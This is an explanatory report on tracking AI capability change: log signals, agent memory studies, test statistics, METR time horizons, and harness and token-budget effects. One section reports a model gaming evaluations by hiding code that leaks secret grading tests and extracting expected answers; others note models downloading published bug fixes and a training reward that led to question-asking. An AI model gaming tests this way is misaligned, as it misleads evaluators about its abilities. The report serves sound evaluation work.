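The most convincing trace is a verified success. If the coding assistant finds and exploits a real software flaw without help, then that configuration of model, tools and budget can do it at least once, whatever it scored in January. The tester still has to confirm that the user didn't supply the crucial step, and has to repeat the task to measure the system's reliability.

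A lack of successes is much weaker evidence. If one session in 10,000 calls for the ability, there is a 61% chance that none of 5,000 sessions will. Users with bad intentions may also avoid a service that keeps logs.

Success rates in logs can rise because users change what they ask for. Suppose the assistant completes 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. In January half the requests are easy, so it succeeds 60% of the time. By June users have learned what it is bad at and 80% of their requests are easy, so it succeeds 78% of the time with no change in ability.

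Longer stretches of unaided work are a similarly ambiguous signal, because users may have stopped checking or the harness may ask for permission less often. Measured time horizons avoid this problem by using tasks of known length. A new pattern of tool use may come from a line in the system prompt. At one point, Cursor's Composer made fewer edits because its training reward had led it to ask questions instead.

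Shadow deployment removes some of the ambiguity. The operator sends the same live inputs to the old and new versions but acts only on the old version's outputs. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this over six rounds of upgrades to a simulated robot that handled objects. Shadow deployment revealed 40% of the upgrade regressions, all of which sandbox tests had missed. The result concerns faults in robot skills, so it is only indirect evidence that the method would reveal new abilities in a language model.

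### When stored experience changes behaviour

Some agents save notes or code as they work and use them in later tasks. Their developers often cite three signs of progress: the stored material accumulates, the agent behaves differently when it can access that material, and a score goes up. Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Artifact-to-Capability* that an agent can display all three without getting better at the part of the task that matters.

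They used Gomoku, a board game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. A program can restore any position exactly and list the good moves, so the team could compare an agent's choices with and without its stored material. They tested three existing designs, each built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Agent | What it stores | Encouraging sign | Closer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Written notes | Found a good move more often | No better at choosing among legal moves |
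| Voyager | Small programs called skills | Set up a winning threat in 20 of 20 games, up from 0 | Never played the winning move |
| DGM | Successive versions of its own strategy code | Internal score roughly doubled | Wins fell from 19 in 20 to none |

**Reflexion.** Ban and colleagues ran the agent twice without notes, and 46.7% of its moves differed between the two runs. With notes loaded, the agent changed its move in 59.8% to 78.2% of 1,756 positions, depending on which notes it had. Only a change above the 46.7% noise baseline counts as an effect of the notes.

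The notes did have an effect. The agent's success rate, the share of positions in which it found a good move, rose from 8.0% to between 9.2% and 10.3%. To find out why, Ban and colleagues split this rate into two parts:

P(good move) = P(legal move) × P(good move, given that it is legal)

Without notes, 49.8% of the agent's moves were legal and 16.0% of those were good, so 8.0% of all its moves were both. With one set of notes, 83.5% were legal and 12.3% of those were good, which raised the overall share to 10.3%. The agent placed fewer stones on occupied points, but its legal moves were good less often. This may be because the newly legal moves came in harder positions. Ban and colleagues checked this for two sets of notes by looking only at positions where the agent moved legally both with and without them, and it still did slightly worse with the notes.

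The agent got better at following the rules, which counts as a capability gain under the definition used here. But a developer would be wrong to report that reflection had taught it to play better Gomoku.

Voyager's failure came from how its skills were combined, so testing each skill separately would have missed it. One skill created strong attacks, and another could recognise a win. But the script that called them first checked whether the opponent was about to win and, if so, blocked immediately. In all 20 games, Voyager blocked when it could have won, and then lost. The 20 games followed only four different sequences of moves, so they are not 20 independent results.

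DGM improved at first. Its third version handled 70.5% of the fixed positions correctly, compared with 48.7% for the original strategy, and took every immediate win. Later versions got worse. The last one still handled 63.0% of the positions correctly, yet it lost all 20 games against an opponent that the original had beaten in all 20. Even a well-designed test of single moves can therefore show improvement when a system has become worse at playing whole games.

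The study covers one game and one underlying model, and open-ended tasks rarely have a program that can list the good moves. But the study's basic comparison would work elsewhere. A tester could give the coding assistant the same bugs with its notes on and off, repeat the "off" condition to measure noise, and count correct repairs instead of changed answers.

### Signals inside the model

A tester with access to the weights can run the same inputs through two versions of a model and compare their internal activity, which researchers call model diffing. Almost any training changes something inside the model, so a difference, like a changed fingerprint, doesn't show which ability changed, if any. To connect a difference to an ability, the tester has to intervene, for example by disabling the changed part and checking whether the model then fails at the task.

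Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, used interventions to find abilities that ordinary prompts did not reveal. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then prompted them for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. Early in training, a model drew something closer to one of the kinds of circle it had been trained on. Later, it still failed when prompted, but produced small blue circles when the researchers adjusted its internal representations directly. The ordinary prompt worked only after further training.

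A flat test score can therefore hide an ability that is already forming. Park and colleagues suggest that this happens in generative models generally, but their main experiments used toy images whose concepts they had all chosen themselves. To look for hacking ability in a language model this way, a tester would first have to find out how the model represents hacking. An ability that appears only when someone alters the model's internal activity is also of little use to a customer with only API access.

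An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes internal monitoring for models that keep learning in use. If researchers had identified, for example, the 50 internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check after every update whether those features were still present. This could be faster than testing thousands of prompts, and might show that a safeguard was weakening before the model's answers changed. The essay calls this "differential interpretability" and presents it as a research gap, since current methods for identifying such features assume that the model doesn't change.

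Checking known features would work better for safeguards than for new abilities. A model could keep all 50 refusal features and still learn to exploit a new kind of software flaw, using parts of the model that nobody was monitoring. The loss of a known feature is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned to do the same job in another way.

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, because the studies used very different systems and measures:

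| Signal | Access needed | Speed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual in a profile | Scores for many models | Days | Good if a test covers the ability | Low, since leaks, filters and harnesses can also cause it | Moderate for differences between developers' models, weaker for updates |
| Component tasks | Ordinary use of the system | Hours to days | High for early gains | Moderate, since the parts may not combine | Suggestive |
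| Fine-tuning forecast | Weights and saved versions | Slow, with many training runs | Good for gains from pre-training, none for new tools | Good on four benchmarks | Moderate, from small open models |
| Checked success in use | Logs | As soon as it happens | Low, since it depends on what users ask | High for that configuration | Strong if present, very weak if absent |
| Success rates and tool patterns | Logs | Continuous | Moderate | Low, since users and tasks change | Weak unless the tasks stay the same |
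| Same tasks with and without stored notes | Control of the agent's memory | Hours to days | Good with enough tasks | High if the tester scores correct choices | Strong for the task tested, but from one board game |
| Internal comparison | Weights | Potentially after every update | Potentially very high | Low without an intervention | Shown in small image models; monitoring during learning is a proposal |

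## Tracking a profile over time: noise, anchors and revised tests

Suppose the coding assistant solved 60% of a set of programming problems in January and 65% in June. It may have become better at programming, but the gain could also be due to luck or to easier problems in June. Testers can limit the effect of luck by using enough problems, and keep the two tests comparable by reusing some of the problems.

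### How many problems are enough?

A tester first chooses a significance level, which is the risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and a power, which is the chance of noticing a real change of a given size. The usual choices are 5% and 80%. The tester then needs roughly this many problems on each occasion:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

Here d is the size of the change, and V is the variance that each problem adds to the measured difference. At the 5% level, the tester raises an alarm if the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is 2.8 standard errors, the tester will raise an alarm about 80% of the time.

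If the tester uses new problems in June, V is 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.4675. With d = 0.05, n is about 1,470 problems on each occasion.

Reusing January's problems greatly reduces this number. A problem that was hard in January is still hard in June, so most of the variation cancels out, and only the problems whose result changed matter. Suppose the assistant newly solves 10% of the problems and no longer solves another 5%. V is then 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.1475, and n falls to about 460. In a typical test of that size, the assistant would gain 46 problems and lose 23. If its ability had not changed, those 69 problems would be split about evenly between gains and losses.

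Erratic answers reduce the saving. If the assistant gained 20% of the problems and lost 15%, the score would still rise by five points, but the tester would need about 1,090 problems to detect the rise. Running each problem several times and comparing the averages removes some of this randomness. Repeated runs can't make up for too few problems, because ten attempts at one problem reveal little about the others.

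### False alarms across abilities and months

A tester who tracks 18 abilities, as in ADeLe, runs 18 tests at once. If the abilities are independent and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%. (ADeLe's scales overlap, so the real risk is probably somewhat lower.)

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A change in an ability then counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0028, and the risk of any false alarm stays at or below 5% even if the abilities overlap. But real changes become harder to detect. Detecting the five-point rise above takes almost 870 reused problems per ability instead of 460.

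The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It allows some false alarms but keeps their expected share of all alarms below a chosen level, such as 5%. The tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/18, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. Suppose the three smallest are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007, and the other fifteen are all above 0.05. The limits for the first three are 0.0028, 0.0056 and 0.0083, so the tester would flag three abilities, compared with only one under Bonferroni.

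For dangerous abilities, where missing a change is worse than running an unnecessary test, a tester could instead screen all 18 at the 5% level and then retest the flagged ones with fresh problems. An unchanged ability would be wrongly reported as changed only if it produced two false alarms in a row, and the chance of that happening for any of the 18 is about 4%.

As with fingerprints, false alarms add up over time. At the 5% level, eighteen tests a month would produce about 11 false alarms a year. A related mistake is to keep adding problems to one comparison and stop as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05. Checking five times, at equal intervals, raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to 14%, and checking ten times raises it to 19%.

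Medical trials have the same problem, because doctors want to stop early if a treatment clearly works. Statisticians handle it by setting a stricter p-value limit for each look. For five looks, Pocock's method requires a p-value below about 0.016 every time. The O'Brien-Fleming method requires extremely strong evidence at the first look and relaxes the limit to about 0.04 by the last. Both work best when the tester sets the number of looks in advance. E-values are more suitable for monitoring with no planned end, as in Stability Monitor.

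### Three runs out of ten, then six

Some tests are too expensive to run hundreds of times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated network that takes 32 steps to attack. In AISI's results from April and May 2026, one checkpoint, or saved version, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

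The success rate doubled, but this is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would divide nine successes between two groups of ten at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 in 37% of cases. Even 8 successes for the newer checkpoint would have given a p-value of 0.07, so it would have needed 9 to reach the 5% level.

A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally good either. If a tester initially thought every success rate equally likely for each checkpoint, the results would imply about a 90% probability that the newer one is better. This is probably too high, since two versions of one model are likely to have similar rates, but an improvement is still more likely than not. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint.

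This calculation also assumes that both checkpoints had the same token budget, harness and version of the network, which the counts don't show. If the newer one had a larger budget, that could explain some of its extra successes, and more runs under those unequal conditions would make the misleading difference look more certain. AISI could resolve this by rerunning both checkpoints under matching conditions.

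Counting the steps completed in each run would give more information than counting finished runs. But 10 runs of 32 steps are not 320 independent results, because an attacker that gets stuck at step 12 never reaches step 13. All the runs also used the same network, so we can't tell from them how well either checkpoint would do against other networks.

Some decisions don't depend on any of this. If a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model can finish such an attack at all, the April result was already enough to require them.

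### Anchor items

A tester can't reuse the same problems forever, because some leak and others become too easy. Testers usually replace part of the test and keep the rest. The unchanged problems, called anchor items, let testers place scores from both versions on one scale.

Item response theory gives one way to do this. Suppose the June test has 200 new items and 50 anchors, and a tester estimates their difficulty from the results of a group of models. The program sets zero at the group's average ability. If the June group is stronger than January's, the anchors will look easier. Say their average difficulty was 0.5 in January and is −0.2 in June. The anchors themselves haven't changed, so the tester adds 0.7 to every June number. A model with an ability of 1.0 on the June scale has 1.7 on the January scale. (If the two scales also have different units, the tester has to stretch one to fit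 the other.)

Anchors can go bad. If most of them became 0.7 easier but one became 2.5 easier, its answer may have leaked, and the tester should drop it. This check fails if all the anchors leaked together, which is a real danger because the tester has used them for longest. If January's snapshot is still available, the tester can run both versions on the anchors and on newly written items:

| | January snapshot | June snapshot | Gain |
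|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| New items | 58% | 62% | 4 points |

In this invented case, most of the gain on the anchors is suspicious, because a real improvement in programming should have carried over to new problems of the same kind.

Testers can also link two tests by giving both to the same models. A snapshot with no stored memory carries nothing over from the first test to the second, as a person would. Suppose three unchanged models score 60, 70 and 80 on the old test and 45, 57 and 69 on the new one. A new model that scores 63 on the new test would have scored about 75 on the old one. This method stops working when providers withdraw the old snapshots, so it helps to include an open model whose weights the tester can keep.

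A series without anchors is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents probably improved, but a shift towards easier tasks could explain part of the rise, as it could for success rates in usage logs. In a breakdown by type of work, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

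### Ceilings and faulty answer keys

A test also loses its value for tracking when it saturates. If the assistant solved 95 of 100 reused problems in January, it can gain at most five. Even a perfect score in June would not be a significant improvement at the 5% level, because five gains and no losses give a p-value of 0.06.

Errors in the answer key can create a false ceiling. If the key is wrong for five of the 100 problems, a model that answers everything correctly will score 95%. A model may also lose points as it improves, because it stops giving the wrong answers listed in the key.

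Correcting the answer key changes the scoring, so the tester should save January's answers and score them again with the new key. The same applies when the grader changes, whether it is a program, a person or another model. If the tester has also rewritten the question, the old answers no longer help, and the tester needs to run the old snapshot again on the new question.

### The time horizon

All these problems appear in the best-known attempt to track AI abilities over several years, the time horizon from the non-profit METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given probability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

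The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. If h is four hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a sixteen-hour task.

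An average of 50% can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) also warns against misreading the horizon as the length of time an AI can work alone, and adds that many people overstate how precise the figures are.

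Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone tracking a model whose horizon jumped within that range could easily mistake a small improvement for a large one.

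### The same models on new tasks

In January 2026 METR moved from its original set of tasks to a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. For 13 of the 53, it revised only the estimate of how long the task takes a human. That left 102 of the 228 tasks in the new set unchanged, and these could serve as anchors.

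METR also ran many of the same models again. The table gives some of the results that METR (2026) published with the new version:

| Model | 50% horizon, old tasks | 50% horizon, new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
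| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |

None of these models had improved or got worse between the two tests, but someone who saw only that Claude Opus 4.5's result rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes might have thought it had improved.

METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, so it tested five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. For Opus 4.5, the new software lowered the horizon from 289 to 270 minutes, and the horizon then rose to 320 minutes with the new tasks. Both changes include some random variation between runs.

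Mixing the two versions would distort comparisons between models. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on the old tasks and 1.5 times as long on the new ones. Comparing GPT-5's old figure with Opus 4.5's new one gives a ratio of 2.3, which is higher than either.

The revision also increased the measured speed of progress, because it lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and considers the new set better overall. A forecaster still has to decide how much of the faster trend comes from the models and how much comes from the choice of tasks.

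METR's confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Opus 4.5 on the new tasks runs from 170 to 729 minutes. METR calculates it with a bootstrap, which randomly resamples the groups of similar tasks, then the tasks in each group and the attempts at each task. This estimates how much the horizon would vary with a completely different set of tasks.

Two models that attempt the same tasks share most of that variation, so a tester may be able to tell them apart even when their intervals overlap. When METR compared the two programs on the old tasks, GPT-4o's intervals overlapped heavily, at 4.2 to 18.1 minutes under the old program and 2.8 to 12.4 under the new one. METR still found a statistically significant difference when it paired the scores task by task.

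### Running out of hard tasks

The new set soon became too easy. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Few of the tasks are that long, and none takes more than 30 hours, so for the strongest models the position of the curve depends heavily on assumptions. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected one of these assumptions, a penalty on steep curves that had made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so it had also made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

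In a post about the effects of such choices, METR (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, as its main example:

| Analysis of the same model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min, very uncertain |

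The second row is the strangest because crediting the model with extra successes shortens its horizon. Under the standard curve, a strong model almost never fails a very short task, so fitting the few that Opus 4.6 does fail flattens the whole curve. With so few long tasks to constrain the other end, the flatter curve reaches 50% at a much longer task length. An update that fixed only some careless mistakes on easy tasks could therefore look like a loss of ability.

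The third row is a test for leaks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and a model might have seen their solutions in training. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%. For Opus 4.6, the horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar machine-learning tasks. METR concludes that the model's scores were probably legitimate and that a handful of tasks can have a large effect.

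The fourth row concerns the human completion times used as the reference for measuring models. METR had people complete only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are likely to be too long, because a task is more likely to be ranked among the longest if someone has overestimated its time. This hardly affected the 50% horizon for models before Opus 4.5, but correcting it might lower the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%. An error that affects only the newest models is particularly bad for tracking because it looks like progress.

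METR reports that most reasonable alternative analyses give results within its published intervals, and that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of analysis. None of these corrections comes close to explaining the rise in time horizon from a few minutes for GPT-4 to several hours for recent models, but they could often explain the difference between two strong models released a few months apart.

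### How to count cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard harness. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests used for grading. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same runs:

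| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement, because each rests on a guess about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. The first assumes that it would have failed. The second assumes that the tasks on which it cheated are not unusual as evidence of its ability, and it leaves no results at all for several of the most informative long tasks. The third assumes that the model would have succeeded. The best evidence of capability would come from repeating the tasks on which the model cheated with the loopholes closed.

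If a tester changed the rule for scoring cheating between two occasions, an unchanged model could appear to become more than twenty times better. Keeping the rule fixed doesn't fully solve the problem. METR finds cheating through automatic searches and human review, so under its standard rule, better detection would lower the measured horizon. METR also believes the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. A tracker should therefore report the cheating rate next to the score and save the transcripts so that someone can apply a new rule to old runs.

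### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR updated its measurements again on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities involved in AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks.

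The longer tasks can measure more capable models, but the open-ended ones are harder to grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A program that checks whether code passes a test will apply the same rule next year, but people judging whether an evaluation is useful may become stricter as they see better work, or more generous as they get used to a model's style. To check for this, METR could mix some of the old designs into the next batch and have its staff grade them all without knowing which model produced each one or when.

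## How far elicitation moves the score of an unchanged model

Suppose that in June a tester still has access to the coding assistant's January snapshot. It solves 60% of a set of programming problems with January's prompts and tools, as it did before, and 72% with the prompts and tools that users have worked out since. The weights, problems and scoring are the same, so the gain comes only from better elicitation.

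The elicitation gap is how far a test result falls short of the best feasible one. It should be reported with a date because the best feasible result changes as methods improve. If a model scored 60% in January and the best method known then would have reached 65%, the gap was 5 points. If the best method known in June reaches 72% with the same model, the January result is now 12 points short. The gap can keep growing as users share prompts, programmers adapt harnesses to the model's behavior, and falling prices make longer runs affordable.

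*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, cites 2024 work by METR in which better elicitation made far more difference on some agent tasks than switching to another version of the model. Researchers who test a model once, with a plain prompt, can therefore be wrong about it a few months later.

### Converting gains into training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways to improve a model after its initial training and sorts them into five categories. The table gives one example of each.

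| Category | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model that uses a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on three kinds of test | Same |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times |
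| Choosing between solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | Same |

A five-point gain may be small on one benchmark and large on another, so Davidson and colleagues asked how much additional training compute would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 40%, and a new prompting method raises its score to 55%. If a similar model without the method would need 5C to reach 55%, the compute-equivalent gain is 5C/C, or 5.

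Toolformer's developers fine-tuned the model, which has 6.7 billion weights, to use five tools, with about 0.1% of the compute used in its original training. It then outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions involving dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train as Toolformer, so they estimate that fine-tuning improved Toolformer's scores by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

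The figure is a rough estimate. The method assumes that developers trained both models as efficiently as possible, but GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size by later standards, so a better-trained model might have matched Toolformer with less than 20 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate.

A gain of 20 also doesn't make a model as useful as one trained with 20 times the compute, because more training helps with nearly everything, while a tool such as a calculator helps with arithmetic. For instance, fine-tuning GPT-3 on human preferences produced a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions, but none on many other language benchmarks. Combining methods can increase the gain. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned data gave a gain of over 67 on mathematics benchmarks, and over 2,000 on two of them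 when the model also generated many solutions and submitted the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues consider it unclear how much such combinations can improve a model in total.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a more recent paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a developer can cut training compute by a factor of 10 by using about 25 times as much inference compute. This substitution has limits, because in every period studied, performance stopped improving beyond some number of tokens.

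### Prompts, tools and harnesses

A single instruction to reason step by step raised the March 2023 GPT-4's score on prime numbers by 24 points. That instruction probably helps less now, because many current models reason before answering anyway.

Tools can raise a score by letting a model look up the answer. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public software projects. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. A tester who gave the coding assistant a browser between January and June could easily have mistaken such downloads for better programming.

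Reported harness effects vary widely in size. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects several large effects, including one on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, found that published scores for GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%, and the difference between the two models may account for some of that.

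Liu and Han point out that nearly all such figures come from single runs, although ten runs of one unchanged setup have differed by up to 6 points. In some comparisons, one harness also has a better connection to the benchmark than another. In an earlier study they cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

To separate harness effects from chance, Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 tasks. On that set, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between harnesses.

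One exception was a Qwen model that scored 8 to 9 points lower in the OpenCode harness, which did not let it continue answers that had reached the length limit. Further work on a harness doesn't always help. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one harness brought a fixed model no significant gain and nearly doubled its token use.

A harness can also change how consistently a model succeeds. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models on long AI research tasks and found that each model's best score in three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses. The average over three attempts varied more, and one model's average rose by 0.055 when it was run in its developer's own harness. The choice of harness therefore matters for claims about what a system can do reliably, even if its best result hardly changes.

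### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Harness effects can be much larger when a harness discards information the model needs. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, released two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The headline scores were 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, includes both:

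| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. Between actions, a model keeps only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long conversation. OpenAI designed these features for its own products. They also made the test cheaper. The Provider Adapter run, which scored 99.9%, cost about $19,000, while the Standard run, which scored 62.7%, cost about $26,000.

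OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Enabling retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its explanation.

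Comparing scores from the two harnesses exaggerates the progress between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which the site itself had published. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. On that harness, the gain is still very large, but it is 55 points instead of 92.

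Elicitation that works on one task may not work on another. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much of the first score apparently came from the skill of the people who built the harness.

### More attempts and larger budgets

AISI researchers have measured how scores change as a model gets more inference compute. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with unusually large token budgets. They used compaction to keep long attempts going, and allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. The table shows how much the average score rose above the level reached at the highest budget that testers typically use:

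| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | New budget, in tokens | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

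The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the starting budgets were generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on the same two benchmarks rose by about 25% when measured from 1 million tokens to 10 million. On HealthBench, by contrast, models gained almost nothing from over 600 times as many tokens.

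Repeated submission raised scores on all five benchmarks. The best submission scored 6.4 points higher than the first on FrontierMath and 17.3 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 9.3 points when models got no feedback and 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right.

These scores count an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct. McFadyen and colleagues found that counting only the first or last submission lowered most scores. A patient asking for medical advice can't try several answers and keep the right one, but a hacker can often check whether an attack worked, so the higher scores are more relevant to hacking.

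Some of the clearest gains from larger token budgets appear in cybersecurity tests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. The post gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points, and the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, at an average cost of around $10 per attempt.

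The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For the strongest models, AISI's estimate of the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

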